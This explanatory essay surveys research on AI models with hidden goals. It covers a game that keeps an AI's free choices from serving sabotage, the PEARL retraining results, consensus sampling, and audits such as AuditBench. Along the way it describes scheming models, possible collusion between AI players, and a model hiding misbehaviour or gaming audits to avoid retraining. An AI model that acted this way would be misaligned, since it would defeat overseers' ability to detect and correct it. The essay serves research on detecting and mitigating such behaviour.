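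*Unexploitable search* proposes a game for training an AI, called Alice, to stop using its free choices for a hidden purpose, even if nobody knows what that purpose is:

1. A second player, Bob, secretly chooses a rule that marks some solutions as evil.
2. Alice submits a solution, and wins if the rule doesn't mark it.
3. If the rule does mark it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked solution that scores about as well.

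If Alice favours particular solutions, Bob can choose a rule that marks them. So if Alice has unlimited computing power, she does best by choosing at random among all high-scoring solutions. If every bad solution has a good one nearby with a similar score, at least half of Alice's solutions are good.

One commenter objected that this still allows far too many bad solutions and saw no way to bring their share close to zero. One of the researchers replied that it may be enough to stop Alice's choices from all serving the same purpose. If sabotage required 20 independent choices to favor it, each with a 50% chance of doing so, it would succeed only about once in a million attempts. But a single serious security flaw can cause a disaster, and the researcher doubted that the game could prevent such flaws. Alice and Bob might also collude if Bob is an AI with the same hidden goal.

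The commenter preferred to train the AI to stay close to what a human would do next. The researcher replied that this holds the AI back once it is more capable than people, and that it keeps needing new human examples. Staying close to the base model that the AI was trained from wouldn't require them. But the commenter worried that a base model might already be scheming or, if it wasn't, might be much less capable than people.

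### Blocking, removing and knowing

A developer worried about a hidden goal could have three aims. The first is to block the behaviour, so that any harmful answers the model produces don't reach anyone. The second is to remove the disposition, so that the model itself would no longer behave badly, even without a mitigator and after further training. The third is to know that the disposition is gone.

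| Method | Blocks the behaviour | Removes the disposition | Shows that it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction of single answers | Yes, if the ground truth has the right structure | No | No |
| Consensus sampling | Mostly, if enough models are safe | No | No |
| Secure global mitigation | Yes, if its assumptions hold | Yes, by replacing the model | Yes, by proof |
| Retraining without knowing the trigger | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
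| Audits and probes | No | No | Partly |
| ARC's planned estimates | Yes, if they work | Yes, if they work | Yes, if they work |

Global mitigation does well in this table, but it currently works only for simple functions and needs a trustworthy canonical model. For language models, developers mostly have to rely on retraining.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well retraining removes a disposition. They trained some models to follow hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They trained others on insecure code, which made them give harmful answers to many unrelated questions. They then tried to suppress the bad behaviour and tested whether it returned after further training, either on the data that had caused it or on ordinary reasoning problems.

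The paper's method, PEARL, starts the model partway through a saved example of bad behaviour and rewards it for recovering. Before treatment, the 20-billion-parameter model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 5.9% and PEARL to 2.0%. PEARL was also usually best at preventing the behaviour from returning. However, for a smaller model trained to follow hints, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against retraining on a large amount of the original bad data.

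He et al. assume that developers have already identified the bad behaviour. Developers can use PEARL without knowing why a model misbehaves, but they need saved examples of the misbehaviour and a way to score how strongly an answer shows it. PEARL therefore can't be used on a model that has never acted on its hidden goal, because there would be no examples.

Researchers test methods for the third aim on models in which they have planted hidden goals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 study of eight auditing techniques that used a game in which auditors examined a model trained to have a hidden objective. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, in 2026. An auditor who finds all of these behaviours might still miss a goal that arose in some other way. A clean audit also doesn't prove that a goal is gone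 if developers trained the model on similar tests, as the experiments with Claude showed.

### What developers lose if they never detect anything

Even a proven global mitigator wouldn't reveal whether the original model had a hidden goal. The tax office might clean Eve's model and then buy another one from her. Likewise, a developer who neutralized a hidden goal without noticing it would have no reason to change the training method that produced it. The next model might be more capable, and the mitigator might not work on it. Someone might also use the original model without the mitigator, for example to help train its successor.

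Christiano also values detection because evidence of misalignment could persuade people to act, provide a basis for regulation and help researchers improve their methods. Neutralizing a hidden goal without detecting it provides no such evidence. This is a serious objection to relying on neutralizing alone, but developers can do both at the same time.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) combines mitigation and detection in an extension of consensus sampling. The extension records the acceptance probabilities when sampling fails, uses them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task, and excludes those models from the group. But a model can disagree with the others because it is better than they are. Kalai and colleagues accept the loss of such a model's answers because it could also be the malicious one. Disagreement is a much stronger reason to exclude a model than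 to conclude that its training went wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser's result implies that no general method can turn mitigation into detection when a question has many valid answers, so developers would also need separate audits.

Christiano warns that if developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, a model that tries to avoid penalties has a reason to prevent them from noticing. ARC still hopes to train models against its estimates of catastrophic behaviour. Those estimates would have to stay accurate even when training pushed a model to make them look good.

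A mitigator that corrects answers after training doesn't create this pressure, because the model isn't penalized for the answers the mitigator replaces. Developers could therefore run one all the time, keep some audits out of training, and use those audits to decide whether to change how they train the next model.
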